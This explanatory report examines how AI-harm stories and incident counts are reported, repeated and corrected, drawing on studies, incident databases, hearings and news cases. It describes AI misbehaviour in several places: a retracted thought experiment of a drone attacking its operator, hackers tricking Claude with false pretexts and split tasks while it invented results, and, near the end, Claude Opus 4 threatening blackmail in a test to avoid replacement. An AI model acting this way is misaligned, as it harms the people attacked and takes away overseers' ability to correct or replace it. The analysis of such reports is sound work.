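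False information has a small average effect on people after it has been corrected. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found a remaining influence of r = −0.05, where zero would mean that corrections had removed the effect completely. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, matched the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had heard the claim several times, or when the correction came late.

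By these standards, Murphy was the best person to correct his own post about ChatGPT, but he called it shorthand instead of telling his followers that the chatbot hadn't decided anything.

Charles and Kendall found something similar with their tables when they showed some participants a misleading story next to an accurate summary that explicitly recommended the right choice. On average, these participants settled between the two. A hearing that pairs a false anecdote with an accurate rebuttal could have the same result, though nobody has tested this on legislators.

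### From a reaction to a law

There is little experimental evidence about the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026. The closest thing to a test is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The consultancy played messages about AI risk to focus groups in July and August 2026, and participants turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. Engagious concluded that one sequence of messages built support for safety rules among conservative and liberal men and women. The sequence began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, went on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Engagious tested these messages as a package and did not randomly withhold the hacking story from some groups, so the tests cannot show what that story added.

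A proper trial could separate that out, but it would still measure opinions, and passing a law takes much more than changing opinions. Only six of the 16 bills in Zelizer's first experiment reached the floor, and only one drew any votes against it. The scholarship bill probably failed because it would have cost more than $200,000 a year, which a few extra cosponsors would not have changed.

To find out whether information changes what becomes law, researchers have to randomise bills instead of legislators. Zelizer did this in a third experiment, where members of a bipartisan caucus of new legislators picked bills at random for extra discussion. Support for those bills rose, especially among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Testing harm anecdotes this way would take dozens of comparable AI bills, with a story attached to a random half of them. The stories would also have to be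 new to the legislators, which rules out the ones that matter most in politics, because legislators have already heard them.

Williams's arrest did change policy in Detroit. Under the 2024 settlement of his lawsuit, the city's police may no longer arrest someone based on a facial recognition match alone. But the arrest would have given Williams grounds to sue even if no legislator had ever read about it. A single case with no control can't show whether the city would have agreed to the same terms without the publicity.

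## What counts of news, hearings and incidents show

A single case like the arrest of Robert Williams cannot show how often such harm happens, or whether people worry about it more than they used to. To answer those questions, researchers have counted news articles, survey answers, congressional tweets and AI incidents, but the totals are easy to misread.

### ChatGPT in the Dutch press

Theories of moral panic predict that news about a threatening new technology grows in volume and becomes more negative, and that the public's views follow. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ChatGPT in the Netherlands. The researchers surveyed the same panel of Dutch adults four times between January and October 2023. After removing careless respondents, they had 1,212 people in the first round and 750 in the last. Anyone who had heard of ChatGPT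 rated how much it would affect society, from 1 (no effect) to 7 (a large effect), and whether it would make society worse (1) or better (7).

They also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that 11 Dutch news organisations published in the same ten months. Software picked out the sentences that mentioned ChatGPT, translated them into English and labelled each one negative, neutral or positive. Its labels agreed reasonably well with a human coder's on a sample of 100 sentences. They scored each article's tone as its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones.

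To link the two, the team estimated what each person had probably read. For each outlet, they multiplied the number of days a week the person read it by the number of articles it had run about ChatGPT in the previous four weeks and by the average tone of those articles. They then added up the results for all the outlets.

The news did teach people that ChatGPT existed. Awareness rose from 56% to 88%, and people who read more coverage heard of it sooner. The evidence supported little else in the theory. Coverage rose and then declined. Its tone stayed about the same, though the share of negative sentences fell. Respondents' views became slightly more positive over time, and reading more negative coverage did not measurably change them.

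The one small, sudden change in the raw averages came between the first and second rounds, in March and April 2023, when the expected effect on society rose from 4.83 to 5.17 and the rating of that effect fell from 3.58 to 3.32. By autumn the rating was back at 3.59. Senator Murphy posted about ChatGPT and chemistry that spring, and such a quick reversal would meet Goode and Ben-Yehuda's test of volatility. But a drop of about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale would be a very mild panic, and part of the change may come from people who had only just heard of ChatGPT and were rating it for the first time.

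The panic hypothesis failed, at least for one country in 2023. Dubèl and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. ChatGPT seemed to threaten skilled workers more than the vulnerable groups that usually feature in panics. Journalists and governments may have become better at handling new technology. The panic may also not have happened yet, because few children were using chatbots. Because the researchers observed no panic, they could not test whether news coverage drives one. They also estimated what people read from people's own accounts of their habits.

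*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) cites an analysis of news from 2010 to 2022 in which 47% of articles centred on AI explicitly discussed risks such as cybercrime, disinformation, surveillance and biased data. It also describes spikes in coverage of generative AI around breakthroughs and policy debates. A spike after a real breakthrough is ordinary news, and the 47% figure doesn't measure how many of those articles exaggerated.

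### What Fox News warns about

Audiences in the same country can also worry about quite different things. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, examined how Fox News, the largest right-wing outlet in the United States, has talked about AI risks since ChatGPT's release. Hansen used discourse analysis, a close reading of how speakers choose and frame their words, and found that Fox mainly presents AI as a Chinese threat to the nation, as a tool of ideological overreach by "the Left", and as something individuals must protect themselves from. Hansen calls this combination a "red-techno scare", a contemporary form of anti-communism.

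*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compares coverage in six countries, reports similar themes in right-leaning outlets. These outlets warned that the government would "make AI woke" and that AI models favour left-leaning news sources such as NPR and *The Washington Post*.

These findings suggest that Americans have reached no consensus about the threat from AI, which counts against the idea of one nationwide panic. They do not show that Fox's warnings are false. Researchers can test whether chatbots favour left-leaning newspapers by asking many chatbots for many recommendations, and calling the worry a scare does not settle the question. Hansen also writes with the openly normative aim of promoting AI for "human flourishing", and a close reading of one channel cannot establish whether it was more alarmed than its rivals.

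### What senators repeat from witnesses

Congressional hearings are one of the few places where researchers can compare what lawmakers heard with what they later said. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages of about three lines each into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values.

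Lawmakers can exaggerate AI's benefits as well as its harms. When discussing benefits, senators dropped a condition, much as Murphy did when he turned Tristan Harris's talk into a post. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of tools that might "one day" help with climate change and cancer, and added that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed "curing cancer" among AI's "enormously productive uses".

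The evidence that senators learned these ideas from industry is weaker. To illustrate the belief in inevitability, Leach quotes William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, saying that the AI genie is "already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got it from Dally's testimony, though he may well have picked it up from someone else in the industry.

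Leach also describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and gives the figure as ten of sixteen. If there were 21 participants, as Leach writes when describing the method, ten is slightly under half. The quotations are examples, and Leach does not count how often senators kept a witness's caveats. Leach's conclusion that the technology "will never live up to" the hype is a forecast, and it has no more proof than the promises it is meant to rebut.

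### Does Congress follow the public?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied the order of events more systematically, using 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 articles from *The New York Times*, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff, who also helped run the email experiment on state legislators, used keyword lists to find messages about AI's ethical and social effects, its economic promise and competition between countries.

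In an average week, members of Congress posted about 6.7 tweets on AI. When the public's tweets rose by one standard deviation (a typical week-to-week swing), Congress posted about 1.5 more, an increase of 22%. Influence in the other direction was only about 2%. A similar rise in *Times* coverage went with 13% more tweets from Congress. In a second analysis, which used earlier weeks to predict later ones, the public also led Congress.

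When Schiff looked at the subjects separately, public discussion of the economic side of AI was associated with a 20% rise in Congress's tweets about it, while the figure for ethics was 13% and could have been due to chance. Schiff concludes that the public has no special influence when it raises ethical concerns. That may be right, but the 13% estimate is too uncertain to show that the influence is absent, or even that it is smaller than for economics.

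The share of congressional tweets about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost nothing to around half in three years, while the share among the public's tweets about AI rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Something other than these Twitter users must have drawn lawmakers' attention to the harms of AI. Briefings are an obvious candidate, though Schiff did not measure them.

Schiff warns that the results don't prove cause and effect, because an outside event could prompt both the public and Congress to tweet in the same week. People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unusual sample of the public, and a tweet commits a politician to very little. All the data predate ChatGPT.

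### How a news story becomes an incident

Politicians and journalists who want a number for AI harm itself usually have two collections to choose from. One is the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, whose human editors gather news stories and other public reports, many submitted by readers, and combine all reports of one event into a single entry. By 2024 it held more than 750 incidents drawn from over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

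The AI Incident Database defines an incident more broadly than the rest of this report does, because it includes an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. According to its editorial guide, the database records public allegations and does not rule on every factual claim. Editors mark the uncertainty with words such as "reportedly" and "purportedly". An entry therefore shows that someone made an allegation in public, and readers have to check the sources to find out whether it is confirmed, debunked or unresolved.

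To count as an incident in the AI Incident Database, a story must describe an actual event. The database lists some stories that its editors turned down. One warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) posed new risks to online relationships, but it gave no specific example. In another, researchers showed that small changes to a street sign could fool image-recognition software, but nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Editors can file such reports as "issues", a separate category for harm that has not yet occurred or come to light.

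The other collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of wealthy democracies. It is compiled mostly by language models. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. A small OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The larger model then reads the individual articles, and if most of them fit a different category, the event is moved to that category. Another model writes a summary of the event.

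The OECD's definition of an incident is the stricter one because it requires actual harm, but its models rely on the text of news articles, which the OECD states it does not independently verify. A false story told confidently could therefore count as an incident. The system also adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that the system is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event, although a further check for similar entries should catch some of the duplicates. A harm that leads to a lawsuit and then a hearing is at particular risk of being counted more than once.

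Both collections count each entry once, regardless of how serious it is. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, reviews the 109 entries added between February and April 2026. One concerns a navigation system that reportedly sent a double-decker bus into a low bridge in Washington state, injuring seven people. Another concerns an AI agent that completed a programming task a project had reserved for a newcomer to learn from.

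Many of the 109 events were not recent. Atherton had been searching news sources in the Balkans and southeastern Europe for cases the editors had missed, and found fake videos of Croatian public figures from 2023 and 2024, so the extra entries reflect a more thorough search rather than a sudden wave of fraud in Croatia. Atherton also mentions in the roundup that *The Guardian* took up an analysis of deepfake fraud from the previous edition. The database draws its cases from the news, and news outlets then report trends from the database, so a journalist who found the same trend in both would not have two independent sources.

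### Bernie Sanders as a hazard

In August 2026, while AI companies were disclosing that their models had broken into outside systems, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development immediately. He cited recent incidents in which AI systems had behaved unpredictably. The OECD's monitor then listed his appeal as a separate entry, titled *Bernie Sanders Urges Leading AI Companies to Pause Development Amid Safety Concerns*.

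The monitor's software classified it as a hazard. According to the software's explanation, which is marked as AI-generated, the coverage reported no specific incident that caused harm, but the concerns amounted to a credible risk of future harm. The monitor lists the type of harm as physical injury.

This is a doubtful reading of the OECD's definition. A hazard is an event in which the development or use of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, and a senator's appeal is neither the development nor the use of an AI system. The incidents behind the appeal may well qualify, but they would then belong in the monitor as separate entries. Judging by the stories they have turned down, the AI Incident Database's editors would probably not have called the appeal an incident.

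Because of its label, the entry on Sanders is included in a combined total of incidents and hazards but not in a total of incidents alone. Anyone who cited the combined total to support his call for a pause would be counting the call as part of the evidence for it.

The OECD's entry *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* also concerns a senator but does not have this problem. Google's Gemma model had invented allegations of sexual misconduct against Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The software classified this as an incident because the model had already produced the false claims. Google responded by removing Gemma from its AI Studio platform.

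### Twice the reports, three times the use

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The annual figure was under 100 in every year before 2022. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. These numbers are provisional because editors keep adding older cases, and the OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been reviewing its earlier entries.

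The press has cited such totals as proof that harm is rising, though it is hard to find a lawmaker who has. Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket* took the OECD's data from a chart by the statistics company Statista, and described an increase from about 50 reports a month in early 2020 to nearly 500 in January 2026 as "A Growing Threat In The Digital Age". The same month, the OECD (2026) reported in a conference presentation that the number of incidents was rising, but that their share of all the AI-related events its system detected in the news was stable. Reports of harm had therefore grown about as fast as news about AI in general.

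The best denominator for counts of AI incidents is how much people use AI, and the amount of news coverage is only a rough substitute. Aviation has a better measure of use in passenger miles. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. No one publishes an equivalent measure for AI.

The number of reported harms can rise while the rate per conversation falls. Suppose that people have 100 million conversations with chatbots in one year and the press reports 200 cases of harm, or 2 per million conversations. The next year, reports double to 400 but conversations triple to 300 million, so the rate falls by a third, to about 1.3 per million. A headline could accurately report either the doubling or the fall.

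Neither figure measures harm itself, because many harms are never reported. The actual rate of harm is the number of reports divided by the number of conversations and by the share of harms that get reported. If that share was 10% in the first year, there were 2,000 harms behind the 200 reports. What happened in the second year depends on how the share changed:

| | Year 1 | Year 2, share unchanged | Year 2, share halves | Year 2, share doubles |
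|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 300 million | 300 million | 300 million |
| Reports | 200 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Share of harms reported | 10% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Actual harms | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 6.7 |

The same 400 reports could mean that chatbots have become more dangerous per conversation or much less so. In this example, the danger per conversation rises only if the share of harms reported falls below two-thirds of its earlier level. Total harm can rise even when the rate falls. In the column where the share stays at 10%, each conversation is safer but twice as many people are hurt. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot would want to know the rate, while a government deciding how many investigators to hire would need the total.

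Nobody knows which way the share has moved for real AI systems. Atherton told Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media attention, which would mean the press now reports a larger share of the harm. But he said that journalists cover only a subset of incidents, and that his database receives only some of those. Europe and California legally require reports of only the most serious incidents. Stanford HAI adds that the database leans towards English-language media and prominent events. The press may also cover a type of harm less as it becomes familiar, since the hundredth deepfake scam is less newsworthy than the first.

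A single entry can also cover many victims. Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. At that rate, Grok would have produced more images in four minutes than the number of incidents the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

Surveys can capture some of the harm that never makes the news, and they show what share of respondents were affected. In a survey of businesses that Stanford's researchers ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Stanford HAI notes that the survey had no respondents in China. The survey also covered only organisations, so it could not count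 someone who bought a useless cream because a fake video showed a trusted local doctor recommending it.

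## AI harm reports that were withdrawn, corrected or never confirmed

Totals like these count every report equally, whether or not anyone has checked it. The history of a single report can show how checking changed it. A US Air Force colonel withdrew his story about a drone that killed its operator, and MIT took down a paper on ransomware. Outsiders have been unable to confirm or refute two later reports, one about Chinese hackers and the other about a Chinese ship.

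### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aviation, held a defence conference in London for more than 200 delegates from the armed services, industry, universities and the media. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), the Society's account of the event, brought his talk to a wider public.

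The blogger Willison (2023) copied out the key passage on 1 June, preserving its original wording. The passage began "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone" and described a mission to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision on whether to fire. In this account, the AI had learned in training that destroying missiles was the preferred result, so it treated the human's refusals as interference and attacked the operator. Hamilton added that after the AI was taught not to attack the operator, it knocked out the communication tower the operator was using.

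The story's basic idea is sensible, since a system trained to collect points will look for ways around anything that costs it points. But the details are hard to reconcile. If the drone needed the operator's approval for each shot, killing the operator would have stopped it from earning more points. The story works only if the drone could fire unless somebody stopped it, and only if the simulation's builders had made it possible for the drone to destroy the operator and the tower.

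The first retellings of Hamilton's story about a drone killing its operator left out or changed details. The headline of The Irish Times' *AI controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) omitted that the test was simulated, although the article included it. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* compared the drone to the film *The Terminator*. One widely shared tweet mentioned the simulation only in an attached screenshot and changed Hamilton's one operator to "the human operators". According to Tuquero's (2023) PolitiFact fact-check, *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, an Instagram video claimed that the drone "had a mind of its own".

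The Society quickly corrected its account, adding a note on 2 June in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force had never run it. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that the simulation had taken place, but explained the mistake differently. She told the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact that Hamilton's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context" (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, 2023). If Hamilton misspoke, the Society probably reported him correctly. *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023), a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, traced the confusion to the Society's post, but the correction contains no claim that the post misquoted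 him.

PolitiFact rated the claim false. Full Fact was more cautious, saying it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run and had no details of where the thought experiment came from. It concluded that there was no evidence for the event because the person who first described it had backtracked, which is enough to call the story debunked.

Hamilton stood by the general claim, saying that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome". Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reproduced the longer version of his correction, in which he added that the example, though hypothetical, illustrated "real-world challenges". He may be right about the challenges, but his talk had presented a thought experiment as a test.

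Lawmakers who later cited the drone story as fact are hard to find. The closest example in the British Parliament is a speech by Earl Attlee, a Conservative peer, in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). He argued that Britain should not willingly adopt fully autonomous weapons, and asked the House to "suppose" that an officer was in control of a drone system during an intense conflict. Nothing connects his scenario to Hamilton's. Unlike Colonel Hamilton, he told his listeners that he was making it up.

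### "80% of ransomware attacks"

In April 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells products for managing cyber risk, produced a working paper called *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. The paper analysed more than 2,800 incidents involving ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It attributed 80.83% of the incidents recorded in 2024 to attackers who used AI. That September, MIT Sloan published an article about the work on its website under the headline "80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence".

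The paper's sentence counts attacks by groups that use AI, while the headline counts attacks that used AI. Suppose a gang carries out eight of the ten attacks in a month and uses a chatbot in only one of them, to translate a ransom note. Then 80% of the attacks came from a group that uses AI, but only 10% used AI. Tristan Harris made a similar unsupported inference from the extinction survey. The ransomware figure also depended on a prior judgement about which gangs use AI. If that judgement was wrong, the figure would be wrong even with a sample of 2,800 incidents.

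Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who follows ransomware gangs, criticised that judgement in the autumn. He complained that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major gang as using AI, and pointed out that it treated Emotet, long-defunct malware, as AI-driven. MIT then took the paper down and put up a notice that it was being updated in response to recent reviews, the technology news site The Register reported in November. Michael Siegel, one of the paper's MIT authors, told the site that its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare.

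The second point is hard to reconcile with the paper, which had given the share to two decimal places. Siegel, like Hamilton, maintained the general claim after losing the evidence for it. Safe Security stood to gain from fear of AI-driven attacks, but the problem with the figure was that nobody could see how the paper had labelled the gangs.

The 80% figure counts as debunked because MIT withdrew it, but the true share is unknown. Beaumont said from his own monitoring that many ransomware gangs did not use AI, but he did not publish a count either, so his criticism doesn't establish that they hardly use it.

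### How much of the hacking Claude did

On 13 November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that two months earlier it had caught a group using its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers got into a few of the targets. They got Claude to help by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

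The figure most people remember is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. That was its share of what Anthropic called tactical operations, such as scanning networks, writing code to exploit weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each attack, to choose the targets, approve the move from scouting to breaking in, and decide which data to take. A share of operations is a poor measure of control, because a person's decision to attack a government agency adds almost nothing to the count.

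Anthropic also reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, including passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The phrase "fully automated cyberattack", which Politico used in April 2026, would therefore be wrong for this campaign even if Anthropic's account is entirely true.

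A day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected the attack speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The original speed was too high by a factor of hundreds or more.

Senator Chris Murphy, whose 2023 post had credited ChatGPT with teaching itself chemistry, immediately wrote that "this is going to destroy us" unless Congress made AI regulation a priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was "being played" by people using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, and Logan Graham, who led the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, appeared at a hearing in December.

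Murphy had better evidence this time. The report came from the company whose product the hackers had misused, and it gave dates, methods and a rough number of targets. But he extrapolated from one campaign with a few successful break-ins to the destruction of "us", a much stronger claim than Anthropic made. LeCun was right that Anthropic could gain from regulation, but he gave no evidence that it had invented or exaggerated the campaign.

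Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own records. Companies normally publish these when they expose a hacking group. Beaumont was again among the critics. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, told Ars Technica he doubted that attackers could get these models to do work that nobody else could.

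The missing traces, such as internet addresses, would have helped defenders and might have let a victim recognise the intruders. They could not have shown how much of the work Claude did, because the evidence for the 80 to 90% figure is in Claude's conversations with the hackers, which Anthropic holds. Anthropic also said that the group relied mostly on common, freely available tools, whose traces would match many other attackers.

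Tentler's doubt is less convincing now. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, which makes Anthropic's report more plausible. It doesn't corroborate the report, because a model that can do such work in 2026 might still have done less of it in September 2025 than Anthropic reported. Hackers' misuse of Claude is confirmed to the extent that Anthropic, which makes Claude, admitted it. Whether Beijing was involved and how much of the work Claude did remain unresolved for anyone without access to Anthropic's data.

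### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which cited no named source. It described an episode that spring, during the American war with Iran, in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's answer, based on public information and classified intercepts, was that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

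The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made it look like any other intelligence product, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. If CNN's sources are right, people in the military could no longer see where the claim came from, much as happens with harm anecdotes outside it. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and cancelled the intercept.

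CNN had four sources for the episode, but fewer for its most dramatic parts. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the story at length. In that extract, two sources describe armed personnel getting ready to board, and two describe military planes in the air. Only one called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN's reporters wrote more cautiously that any operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked" growing into an armed conflict.

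Other outlets dropped CNN's caution first. Just over an hour after a Californian television station posted CNN's story, Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) said that the chatbot had "nearly dragged the U.S. into a shooting war". By that evening, Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) had turned the planned boarding into an attack, though it credited the claim to a report. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) presented one source's remark as something that "insiders revealed". Its headline also blamed a strategy that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced in January. CNN had described that strategy as background, and an analyst might have used a chatbot without it.

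The phrase about war came from CNN's story, but these outlets left out that it was one unnamed person's opinion. Like CNN, other outlets did not assert the claim themselves. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an agency story, said in its headline only that the US had almost boarded the ship. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* said that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. Since officials caught the error in time, it called the result "merely a misuse of resources".

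A war would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, and neither side to back down. The four sources may have known how close the boarding was, but nothing suggests that any of them knew what Beijing would have done.

Even the claim that the intelligence was false depends on the sources' word. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so readers cannot check the chatbot's answer against the cargo. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, and the Pentagon does not seem to have answered publicly since.

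The lack of a denial is weak evidence that CNN's story was accurate. The administration had a strong reason to embarrass CNN if the story was wrong, since President Trump announced the same day that he was barring its reporters from the White House. But the armed forces stay silent about both accurate and inaccurate stories when the details are classified.

### What the senators asked for

Within four days, three Democratic senators had demanded investigations in a letter to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The three, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, lead their party on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels. Their letter, quoted at length in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), was more careful than most of the headlines. They referred to "a public report" of an aborted operation and to "potential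 AI-hallucination", and called the episodes "potential mistakes".

They were less careful about what the episodes had in common. The letter grouped the ship incident with a missile strike in Minab, Iran, that hit a school and killed an estimated 120 children. Public reports blamed an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated geographical data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that investigators' two central findings were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not communicate with each other. Those findings are compatible with outdated data in a targeting system, but they describe a different kind of failure from a chatbot making up a ship's cargo, so better chatbots might have prevented the alarm over the ship without preventing the strike on the school.

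The senators also mentioned public reports that AI targeting platforms had "repeatedly generated spurious outputs". According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. Neither the sources nor the senators gave figures that would put these errors in context, such as the number of intelligence reports analysts had prepared with AI or the error rate of reports prepared without it.

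Other people used the same story to support different general claims. Raw Story's *'Truly alarming': Backlash erupts after false report 'almost started a war'* (2026) collected some of them on the day the story appeared. Patty Nieberg, a military reporter, thought the danger was people "too lazy to check" an algorithm's fabricated output. Travis Akers, a retired Navy intelligence officer, saw "pure incompetence" at the Pentagon. The senators blamed an administration that had put speed ahead of governance. One episode isn't enough to decide between these explanations, and all of them may be partly right.

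But the senators mainly wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the facts of both cases, look for other serious failures that nobody had disclosed, and make more of their findings public. Lawmakers can reasonably ask for such checks based on a report that may turn out to be wrong, but they would need more evidence to pass a law that assumes the report is true.

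### A false report and an uncheckable one

Because Hamilton retracted his story, it can't be used as evidence of what drones do, but his retraction doesn't show that autonomous weapons are safe. MIT's withdrawal likewise removed evidence about the use of AI in ransomware without showing that attackers don't use it.

The ship report is still evidence, but outsiders can only partly judge how strong it is. Four sources who each saw the operation independently would be strong evidence, while four who had read the same internal email would be little better than one, like the friends in Kuran and Sunstein's example who all got their opinion from Ames. CNN's readers cannot tell which kind of sources it had. Anthropic's account is slightly more credible because the company reported that Claude had invented results, which someone who only wanted to advertise the model's power would probably have left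 out.

Whether a report gets corrected also depends on who is able to contradict it. Hamilton spoke under his own name about his own employer, so the Air Force could say that it had run no such simulation. The correction appeared the day after Willison copied out the passage. A story about a classified operation, told by people who cannot be named, may never be corrected even if it is wrong. The list of debunked AI stories therefore probably overrepresents those that were easy to check, and a story's absence from it is poor evidence that the story is true.

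Someone with access to the records could still settle both unresolved reports. An inspector general could read the analyst's report and ask what was on the ship. Anthropic could let an independent investigator examine its records of the hacking campaign without publishing them. Until then, the evidence is not strong enough to support the claim that "AI almost started a war with China" or the claim that CNN's sources made the episode up.

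## Laboratory tests retold as real events

Hamilton described a test that nobody had run. Researchers also run real tests involving fictional people, and retellings can present these tests as events that happened to real people. Such retellings are often easier to check than Hamilton's story because the original account is public. In the best-known case, from May 2025, an AI model threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair.

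### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic described its test of Claude Opus 4 in the system card, a safety report it published with the model. The researchers asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

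Nobody told Claude to blackmail anyone, but the researchers designed the scenario so that Claude could only use blackmail or accept its replacement. According to Anthropic, Claude strongly prefers to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision, but in this scenario such means could not help.

The well-known 84% figure is the share of rollouts, or individual runs of the scenario, in which Claude used blackmail, not a share of users, conversations or real attempts to switch Claude off. It comes from a version in which the emails described the replacement as more capable than Claude but with the same values. Claude used blackmail more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. Anthropic's description of the test doesn't give the number of runs.

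The same system card calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", a description that covers the whole range of the researchers' tests. The 84% rate comes from one scenario they built to produce the behaviour. Anthropic added that the behaviour was more common than in its earlier models, and that it did not seem to reflect a tendency "present in ordinary contexts".

### The test setting in the news

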